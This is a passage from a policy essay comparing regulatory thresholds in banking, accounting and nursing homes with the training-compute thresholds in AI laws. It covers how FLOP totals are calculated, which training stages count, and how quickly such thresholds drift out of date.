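The old requirements would have exposed a serious problem at Silicon Valley Bank. One required a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover its expected outflows during 30 days of stress. The Federal Reserve calculated that in December 2022 the bank had about 91 percent of what it would have needed, a gap of roughly $8 billion. By the end of February 2023 the gap was about $14 billion. The new framework did not yet apply any version of this test to the bank, and the bank would have passed the weaker version due later that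 year. Under the old framework, the Fed would also have begun stress testing the bank in 2020 instead of 2024.

But under the old rules, Silicon Valley Bank's foreign exposure would have triggered that 30-day test, rather than its size. The full test applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the bank had passed the second line in 2020. The old framework would therefore have covered a dangerous bank partly by luck, through a number that had little to do with why it failed. The Fed also noted that the bank might have changed its business to stay below the lines, or held more liquid assets if it had crossed them. The Fed's review, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), concluded that tougher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might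 not have saved it.

Raising the line delayed closer supervision by at least three years, according to the Federal Reserve. Supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank between 2017 and 2019, even though it was growing rapidly. They were also reluctant to prepare it for stricter requirements, because senior officials worried that staff would "pull forward" obligations the bank did not yet have. When the bank crossed the line, there was no proper plan for the transition. The regional Fed office asked for 12 more people the following month and got approval in June. Staff described a "cliff effect". Michael Barr, who led the review, later pointed out that much of the risk had built up before the bank reached $100 billion, as American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors have stepped-up vigilance since SVB* reported.

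The higher line does not explain why supervisors then acted slowly. By November 2021, the new team had found serious weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity. It considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials decided that they needed more evidence. The bank received the lower rating in August 2022. That rating created a rebuttable presumption of informal enforcement action, meaning that the Fed should take such action unless it had a good reason not to. The agreement setting out what the bank had to fix was still a draft when the bank failed.

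The bank had 31 open supervisory findings by then. Only six were about liquidity and one about interest rates, while about a dozen were about computer systems and data. This fits the criticism, made in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), that examiners were acting rather like management consultants and should have concentrated on the core financial risks. The Fed's inspector general was also harder on the supervisors than Barr had been. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general blamed the changes in the law for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

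An independent review commissioned later has reached a similar view of the supervisors. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reported that they had known of major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure and had not acted appropriately. The review's preliminary findings are not fully independent confirmation, because they assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026).

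The higher line probably left supervisors less time to learn about the bank, and they lost most of the remaining time through their own caution. The line did save expert hours, but on a bank that needed more attention.

### Accounting

Accountants call all their requirements "standards", including many that are rules in the sense used here. The usual example is the treatment of leases. A company that rents a machine for nearly all of its useful life is much like one that borrowed money to buy it, and investors would like to see the debt. American accounting long treated a lease as a purchase if, among other tests, it lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's life. The international test was whether the lease covered the "major part" of that life. For a machine with a ten-year life, a lease of seven and a half years met the American test and one of seven years and four months did not, although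 the two are almost the same transaction.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran experiments in which experienced finance officers classified a lease under an accounting standard with either more or less precise wording. Officers given the more precise wording were more likely to make the aggressive choice, which was to keep the debt off the balance sheet. Officers given the less precise wording had no numerical threshold to justify that choice. They were more concerned that regulators or courts might later challenge their decision, and more inclined to report the lease's economic substance.

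The experiments give good evidence about cause, because the rule's wording differed while the transaction stayed the same. But the finance officers were deciding a hypothetical case, with no bonus or share price at stake. The experiments also measured how people reported, not how long an auditor would need to check the result. An auditor can compare a lease with a 75 percent line in minutes. Deciding whether seven years and four months is the "major part" of ten years takes more judgment, and so does working out whether a company chose that length to avoid the rule.

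### When did a simple line work?

The leverage ratio did best for large banks with complicated assets, before any international rule set a minimum for it. A compute threshold may also do well at first, while developers have no legal reason to use less compute. But bank regulators could test their ratio against 37 failures in a single crisis. The lawmakers who chose compute thresholds had no comparable list of dangerous models, so they had much less evidence that they had picked the right measure or number.

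The Silicon Valley Bank case is the closest match to AI law in form. The asset-size line was useful only if skilled examiners were ready to review the banks that crossed it. They also needed permission to look at a bank that was approaching the line quickly. An AI agency could have even less warning, because a developer can cross a compute threshold in a single training run, while the bank took years to outgrow its supervisors.

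The nursing homes are more relevant to what a developer must do once a law covers it. A list of several hundred required safeguards could easily lead to the same selective checking and paper compliance. But 31 broad standards for AI might not work as well as Australia's did, because Australian inspectors visited many similar homes, shared an understanding of decent care with the people who ran them, and could ask the residents about their care. Specialists still disagree about what safeguards are adequate for a frontier model.

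Open wording also made finance officers more careful, partly because they expected someone competent to question their decisions. If an AI developer knows that the regulator has nobody able to question its decisions, a standard gives it much less reason to be careful.

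## Why did AI lawmakers choose training compute, and what does it take to apply the line?

The first compute threshold to take legal effect anywhere was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. By then the European Union had adopted its own threshold, and American states followed.

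| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What a developer above the line must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Notify the government, report how it protects the model's weights, share red-team results |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
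| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force | Report safety incidents; heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | 10^26 | Enacted | Publish safety information, report incidents |

Weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and finds that all of them are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

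The European line is a tenth of the main American ones. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, put the cost of a training run at roughly $10 million at the lower line and $100 million at the higher one. Very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many companies, probably including the French developer Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law.

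California legislators raised the bill's revenue line from $100 million to $500 million to answer its opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A company with revenue below the line that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP therefore has only the lighter duties. An accountant can check the revenue figure, but checking the compute figure takes someone who understands how companies train models.

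### The case for counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of compute thresholds. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with a lower loss can usually do more, which makes them more dangerous if misused. People also rely more on capable models, so their failures matter more.

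Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They accept that other measures track risk better, including direct tests of a model's abilities and "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in training methods. But those are much harder to measure, and some, such as test results and user numbers, come too late because they require a model that has already been built or released. A developer can estimate training compute before starting the run, which gives an agency time to prepare.

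Compute is also fairly easy to calculate, and a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a developer used without learning the model's design. Models that use more compute generally cost more to train, so a high threshold mostly spares companies that couldn't afford to comply.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to game. A bank can game a leverage ratio by buying riskier assets, but a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. That seems right as long as the design and training method stay the same. The threshold gives less protection against a developer that finds a more efficient method, which is one reason it can go out of date.

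They want compute to serve only as a first filter that determines which models the law covers. A developer whose model crossed the line would have to notify the regulator and investigate the model's risks, and the results would largely determine which safeguards the model needs. A legislature could also require some precautions as soon as a model crossed the line, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Most of the requirements in the 2023 order and the EU Act fit this approach, since they concern notification, testing and reporting.

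### Working out the number

Software that counts operations while a program runs can be surprisingly unreliable, so people usually calculate training compute instead. One method uses the size of the model and the amount of data. A model's size is its number of parameters, another name for its weights. The data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. So, for language models of the usual design,

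training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 10 percent below the European line and less than a tenth of California's.

The second method estimates compute from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second in a common number format. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. But chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the estimate also needs a utilization rate, the share of its top speed that the chip actually achieves. If the invented developer ran 10,000 A100s for twelve weeks at 40 percent utilization, the total would be about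 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the first method. At 50 percent, it would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the model would be over the European line. An official who knew the number of chips and the hours but not the utilization rate couldn't tell whether the model was over the line.

Officials can also misapply the first method, because many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula should count only the active ones. If a model has 1.5 trillion parameters but uses 150 billion for each token, training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who used all 1.5 trillion in the formula would get a figure ten times too high.

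Another problem is that a threshold in FLOP counts every operation the same, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can double its count without using more chips or time.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures from outside, discussed the news in comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that some of the Claude Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but now guessed that they were trained in 16-bit format on about 25,000. The new guess implies a quarter of the operations, because it halves the number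 of chips and each chip does about half as many operations per second in 16-bit format. The revised figures are still guesses, but they suggest that a knowledgeable outsider can misjudge a well-known model's training compute by a factor of four, which is enough to put the model on the wrong side of a legal line.

### Which training counts

Someone at Anthropic also had to clarify that its figure included training done after pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of data. After that run, developers fine-tune the model on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

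The EU Act's preamble says the total should include all compute used to improve a model before its release, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. California's SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, so there is no evidence for a threshold that also counts fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at different companies, so measuring the compute each time would be impractical.

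The point about size is weaker now, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, especially to train models that reason at length before answering. Both ways of counting may also miss large gains in capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer achieves that with 1 percent more compute, counting the extra 1 percent hardly changes the total, although the model has become much more capable.

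For a model near the line, though, what gets counted can determine whether it is over. The invented model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. Suppose a model of the same size wrote 2 trillion of its training tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because there is no backward step, so writing those tokens took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If reinforcement learning took another 10^24, the total is 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the European line, but the model would be under it if only pre-training counted.

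Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes responsible as the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it can use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for the most powerful models is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the invented model, the limit would be about 3.5 × 10^24. A small company that fine-tuned it on 300 A100s for a month at 40 percent utilization would use about 10^23, roughly a thirty-fifth of the limit, so it could tell without an expert that it was under the limit.

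SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a fixed line for this instead. A model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new model, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset that figure later. It also would have set a cost test of $10 million, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", at the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning began. Even a precise number can depend on a standard, since somebody would have had to decide whether the developer's assessment was reasonable.

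### Who can check a company's figure?

Most models don't need an exact count. A model a thousand times below the line will stay below it under any of these counting methods, and a developer can establish that with one multiplication. Accuracy also matters less when training compute is growing quickly. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was increasing about fourfold a year, and concluded that the exact counting method was not critical. On that trend, a developer that undercounted by a sixth would cross the line about seven weeks late.

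A compute figure near the line is harder to check. The regulator would need an engineer who had trained large models or worked closely with people who had. The engineer would ask the developer for its records and calculate the total twice, once from the number of active parameters and the token count, and once from chip use and the number format, then find out why the answers differed. This might take a few days if the developer cooperated. A lawyer could check the arithmetic but probably wouldn't notice that a stage of training was missing. A small agency could manage with one or two such engineers, or share them with another agency, since few models come close to the line in any year.

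If the developer rented its chips, the engineer could also compare its figure with the cloud company's records, but a developer that owns its data centers has no such outside records. The engineer can also check only the runs that the agency knows about. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, argued that secret training was very unlikely because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to the government about it. That is plausible at 10^26 FLOP but less reassuring at 10^25, where Clark's cost estimate was about $10 million.

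When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was still no agreed way to measure training compute, and they recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that several of the largest AI developers set up. The European Commission's research service also turned to outsiders for *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the EU's line should work. Heim was one of its four authors. So the compute threshold does let a regulator manage with fewer staff, but partly because the regulator borrows expertise from the companies it regulates and from a small group of researchers. An agency that relied on the companies' method would need at least one person who could tell when it favored the companies.

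Most of the skilled work begins after a model crosses the line. Clark pointed out that governments would have to hire people who could interpret these models' test results. An engineer who can count operations doesn't necessarily know whether a model's answers about viruses would help someone make a weapon.

### How well does compute track danger at any one time?

A compute threshold would fit badly even if the technology stopped changing. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, so scaling laws offer no natural place to draw the line. Particular abilities can appear more suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from how tests are scored, since a nearly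 right answer gets the same score as a wild guess. But a jump in the ability to plan a cyberattack could matter a great deal even if the underlying improvement was gradual. When lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as thresholds, nobody had found a jump in danger at either level.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker pressed this point in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), asking whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. If they don't, a fixed line separates models by the compute used to train them and is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had misdescribed the laws, which mostly use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look.

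Using compute as a filter answers the objection that it is too crude to measure danger, because a filter can acceptably catch many harmless models if the first duty is only to notify and test. But it doesn't help with dangerous models that the filter misses. A regulator that has exempted a model from testing may learn of its mistake only after someone has been hurt, and Hooker's question is most troubling in these cases.

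How often that happens depends on the kind of model. The 2023 executive order set a line for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, which suggests that its drafters did not believe one number could fit both. A program that generates sexual images of real people without their consent needs far less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Transformer conceded that compute thresholds are poorly suited to that problem and to racial bias in AI models. It defended them for dangers that no model yet posed, such as serious help with building a bioweapon, arguing that these would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That argument is much stronger for general-purpose language models than for specialized models.

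The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its California Report in 2025 and advised lawmakers not to use compute alone. In published comments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) praised the draft for recognizing that different risks call for different tests for which AI systems a law covers. A law against discrimination by algorithms, for example, concerns different AI systems from a law on cyberattacks. SB 53 added a second measure, the company's revenue, which shows whether the company can afford to comply but not what its model can do.

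California may broaden the scope of its AI rules further. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If legislators take "all" literally, small developers below the compute threshold would no longer be fully exempt, and the state would have many more companies to check.

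Investors and some politicians worry more about over-inclusion. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed 10^25 FLOP cutoff, saying it was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and could burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His estimate puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, ten times the ceiling that Anthropic gave days later for most of its models that year. The two figures may not conflict, since Anthropic's largest models could have used more. But a legislator's idea of how many developers a 10^25 line would catch would depend heavily on which figure they took as typical of the frontier.

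The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argues in *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* that thresholds based on how a company develops its models often fail to spare small firms. It proposes using revenue instead. A compute threshold can indeed catch a small firm, because a young company can spend investors' money on an enormous training run long before it has many customers. But that run could produce a dangerous model just as a rich company's could, and a law based only on revenue would not cover it. California combines compute and revenue thresholds, so its law covers the model but gives the company lighter duties.

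### Should the duty depend on expected danger instead?

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who had both worked at OpenAI, argued publicly about compute thresholds. Achiam preferred a fuzzier duty that depended on how dangerous a developer should expect its model to be. Shavit defended the thresholds because they protect small models from regulation. The exchange drew renewed attention to Transformer's 2024 article, which makes Shavit's case more fully.

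Critics of compute thresholds often want governments to look at a model's actual risks instead. An article in Transformer replied that someone would then have to test every new model for dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford but many startups couldn't. The article proposed that developers test every model above a compute threshold, and that the government restrict only those whose results were concerning. If a generation of models proved harmless, the threshold could rise.

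Achiam's approach need not involve all that testing. Under a duty based on expected danger, a developer could conclude in an afternoon that its customer-service chatbot was harmless, if everyone agreed on what harmless models look like. Such a duty could also cover a small biology model that a compute threshold would miss. But a small company unsure whether its unusual model was dangerous would probably need to hire an adviser. With a compute threshold, it can multiply the model's parameter count by the number of training tokens and by six to find out whether the law applies.

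Shavit's argument is more convincing for general-purpose language models far below the frontier, because the line spares many developers that work and probably misses little. Achiam's is stronger for specialized models, where compute is a poor guide and a developer is likely to know more about the danger than any regulator. But Achiam's argument depends on developers being honest about what they expect, or on the regulator having staff who can tell when they aren't.

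## How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

Proxy drift is the change over time in how well a proxy tracks the risk it stands for. The age limit for airline pilots drifted slowly enough that Diver could still narrowly defend it after 24 years. A compute threshold drifts much faster, and in two directions. Developers run more chips for longer, so every year more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are ordinary by then. Meanwhile, researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so models below the threshold start to have abilities that once required a very large training run.

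A fixed compute threshold becomes both more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive over time. Moving it reduces one error but increases the other, because a higher threshold exempts more of the small, capable models along with the ordinary ones, and a lower threshold covers more of both.

### More models above the line

When President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, no model on the market had reached it, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so. Extending the trend, Epoch AI forecast around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, a doubling about every 13 months between those dates.

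The forecast uses a database of publicly announced, notable models whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate. It counts only models that involved a new training run, so lightly adapting someone else's model doesn't add to the total. Many published models are missing from the database. For a threshold well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI says the true number of models could easily be four times its projection.

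The count rises because the largest training runs keep growing. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training run in the world today would have about a tenth of the compute of the largest run 20 months from now.

Epoch AI has also counted existing models, and found 33 publicly disclosed ones trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. This count can't confirm the forecast of 30 models above the American threshold, because it uses the European threshold and dates from when Google's Veo 2 was a recent video model, well before late 2026. There were no standard tests to help identify image and video models that might qualify, so the researchers went through the leading services one by one, looking at which outputs users preferred and how much computing power each developer had.

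A law could instead set a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The threshold would rise as the largest run grew, and the number of models above it would depend on how many companies kept up with the leader. Forecasters can compare fixed and relative thresholds by simulating the training compute of each year's new models and counting how many exceed each threshold. A relative threshold should give an agency a steadier caseload, but models would no longer be covered once the leading companies had trained much larger ones, whether or not the older models were safe.

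Whether a longer list of models is over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that has fallen far behind arguably no longer belongs on the list. The American state laws address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless because a rival has released a better one. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was dangerous in 2025, the 200 models above the line in 2030 may all be dangerous too, unless defenses have improved. Maldonado objects that a line meant for a handful of models is on course to cover a couple of hundred, which is a stronger point about workload than about danger.

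If the number of models grows from 30 to 200 in three years, that would add about 57 a year. At our invented figure of 60 expert-days per assessment, assessing them would take about 3,400 expert-days a year, or 15 to 16 full-time specialists. The ten frontier models a year in the earlier example would need fewer than three.

### The same ability for less compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for measuring the other direction of drift. Its preferred estimate is that the compute a developer needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A different version of the model gave 8.6 months.

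Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a better method can save compute by reducing the parameters or the tokens needed for the same performance, and the two rates of improvement add together. As an invented example, if the parameters needed halved every 20 months and the tokens needed halved every 14.5 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months.

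If h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months is

compute needed = original compute × (1/2)^(t/h)

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when the executive order came out, would need roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026. That is 4.75 halvings in 38 months, a reduction by a factor of about 27. A tenfold reduction takes about 27 months. These results change greatly between the two ends of the confidence interval for the halving time.

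| Halving time | Compute needed in December 2026 (FLOP) | Time for a tenfold fall | When the capability drops below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 3 × 10^23 | 15 months | January 2025 |
| 8 months | 4 × 10^24 | 27 months | January 2026 |
| 14.3 months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 48 months | October 2027 |

California's threshold would miss the capability in all three cases. The European threshold would still cover it in December 2026 only if progress had been slow. The fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of more than 50, so an agency that wanted to correct its threshold couldn't get the new number from this estimate.

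The American threshold was also going out of date before any model crossed it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 took only a quarter of that by February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3.

### Does progress come smoothly?

The halving time is an average over many years, and progress may be much less regular. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain to two changes. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At 2023 compute levels, that switch reduced the compute needed 352-fold, which is 72 percent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from the second change, in how developers divided compute between a bigger model and more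 data.

The savings also depended on scale. The estimate of smooth progress implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for very small training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement expected from chips alone over a decade under Moore's law.

Both of those changes happened before October 2023. Extending the eight-month halving time beyond that date assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as the transformer, or enough smaller ones to match it. If progress comes in bursts, a threshold might remain suitable for a couple of years and then go badly out of date in a few months. An agency that reviews its threshold on a fixed schedule could easily update it too late.

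Some evidence suggests a burst in 2026. In a comment on backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that new training methods available that year cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls that far in about 13 months, so the guess, if right, is roughly in line with the old trend.

AI itself may now be speeding up the research. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress as overall capabilities improving at least twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a published investigation that it already had. The definition covers progress in general, so it doesn't give a halving time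 for training compute. But if the halving time had fallen from eight months to four in February 2026, the capability in the example would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in December, less than half the earlier figure, and the next tenfold fall would take 13 months instead of 27.

### What Anthropic disclosed

All of these figures are estimates from outside the leading companies or extrapolations from old data. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models is more direct evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on December 4 that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish thought people had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

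This is strong evidence that a 10^26 line misses models it should cover. One of the two or three leading developers has been releasing models near the top of the field that fall below the line used in California and New York. McCandlish said that relying on that line alone had also left the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

McCandlish's statement is weaker evidence about the speed of drift, because it included no figures for individual models and no series over time. Some of the surprise arose because outsiders had guessed wrong, and a model that was always below the threshold hasn't drifted. Nesov also pointed out that, because McCandlish said "most", the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If they did, the threshold still covers those two and misses the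 models just beneath them.

Anthropic benefits from looking more efficient than its rivals, but its disclosure is still more believable than a company's claim that its own models should escape regulation. AI companies normally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a downside. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most others.

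The European debate has gone the other way. As Ansari notes, a study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission's research service recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. If both proposals succeeded, the EU and California would swap their current thresholds. Both proposals are defensible, because a threshold can become either too low or too high over time.

backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model takes less compute than people thought, someone might be able to train a dangerous one on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods reduce that by a factor of three, someone who wanted to match it would still need 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers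 are guesses, but if they are right, the matching model would be exactly at California's threshold, and any further saving would put it below.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the loss.

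In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, then fitted two connected straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to falling about 14 percent.

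Loss can fall because a developer used more compute or because it used compute better, and OpenAI's measurements don't separate the two. We therefore can't divide the eight-month halving time by seven and conclude that the compute needed for a given ability now halves every five weeks. Using more compute puts new models further above the threshold, where a regulator will see them, but better methods make models more capable without raising their compute figures, which a fixed threshold can't detect. To tell these apart, a regulator would need each model's training compute as well as its loss.

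The sudden change may also have a fairly mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, while its researchers' improvements piled up. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements and used computing power that it already had. The steep part of the curve would then reflect a company catching up, and it should flatten out. This explanation fits the timing well. gw doesn't claim to have proved it, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

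Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores if uncorrected. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, and the token change, made in 2024, is a poor explanation for a break in 2026.

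The same break doesn't appear in ECI and MCI, two broader indexes that summarize what finished models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a December 5 note in which METR hypothesizes that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. For a lawmaker, the indexes are probably the better guide, since the danger comes from the finished model. They give no reason to think that a compute threshold is now going out of date seven times faster.

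### Gains after pre-training

The flat part of OpenAI's curve is at least as much of a problem for a compute threshold as the steep part. Mowshowitz observes that pre-training loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that reinforcement learning doesn't affect pre-training loss.

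Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure such gains using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple linear model predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its perplexity after pre-training and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this type improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) remained with pre-training quality held constant.

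So under a law that counted only pre-training compute, models below the threshold could keep getting more capable even if pre-training methods stopped improving. The EU and California also count compute for reinforcement learning, which helps if developers use a lot of it, but not if they get better results from the same amount. Nineteen models are a small sample, and release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not apply to models with private weights. Even so, the effect seems to be large.

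### Computation at answering time

Training compute stops accumulating when training ends, but a finished model can become more capable if it uses more compute on each answer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, check its steps and start again, or produce many answers so that a user or another program can pick the best. Running a trained model is called inference, so developers call the compute it uses inference-time compute.

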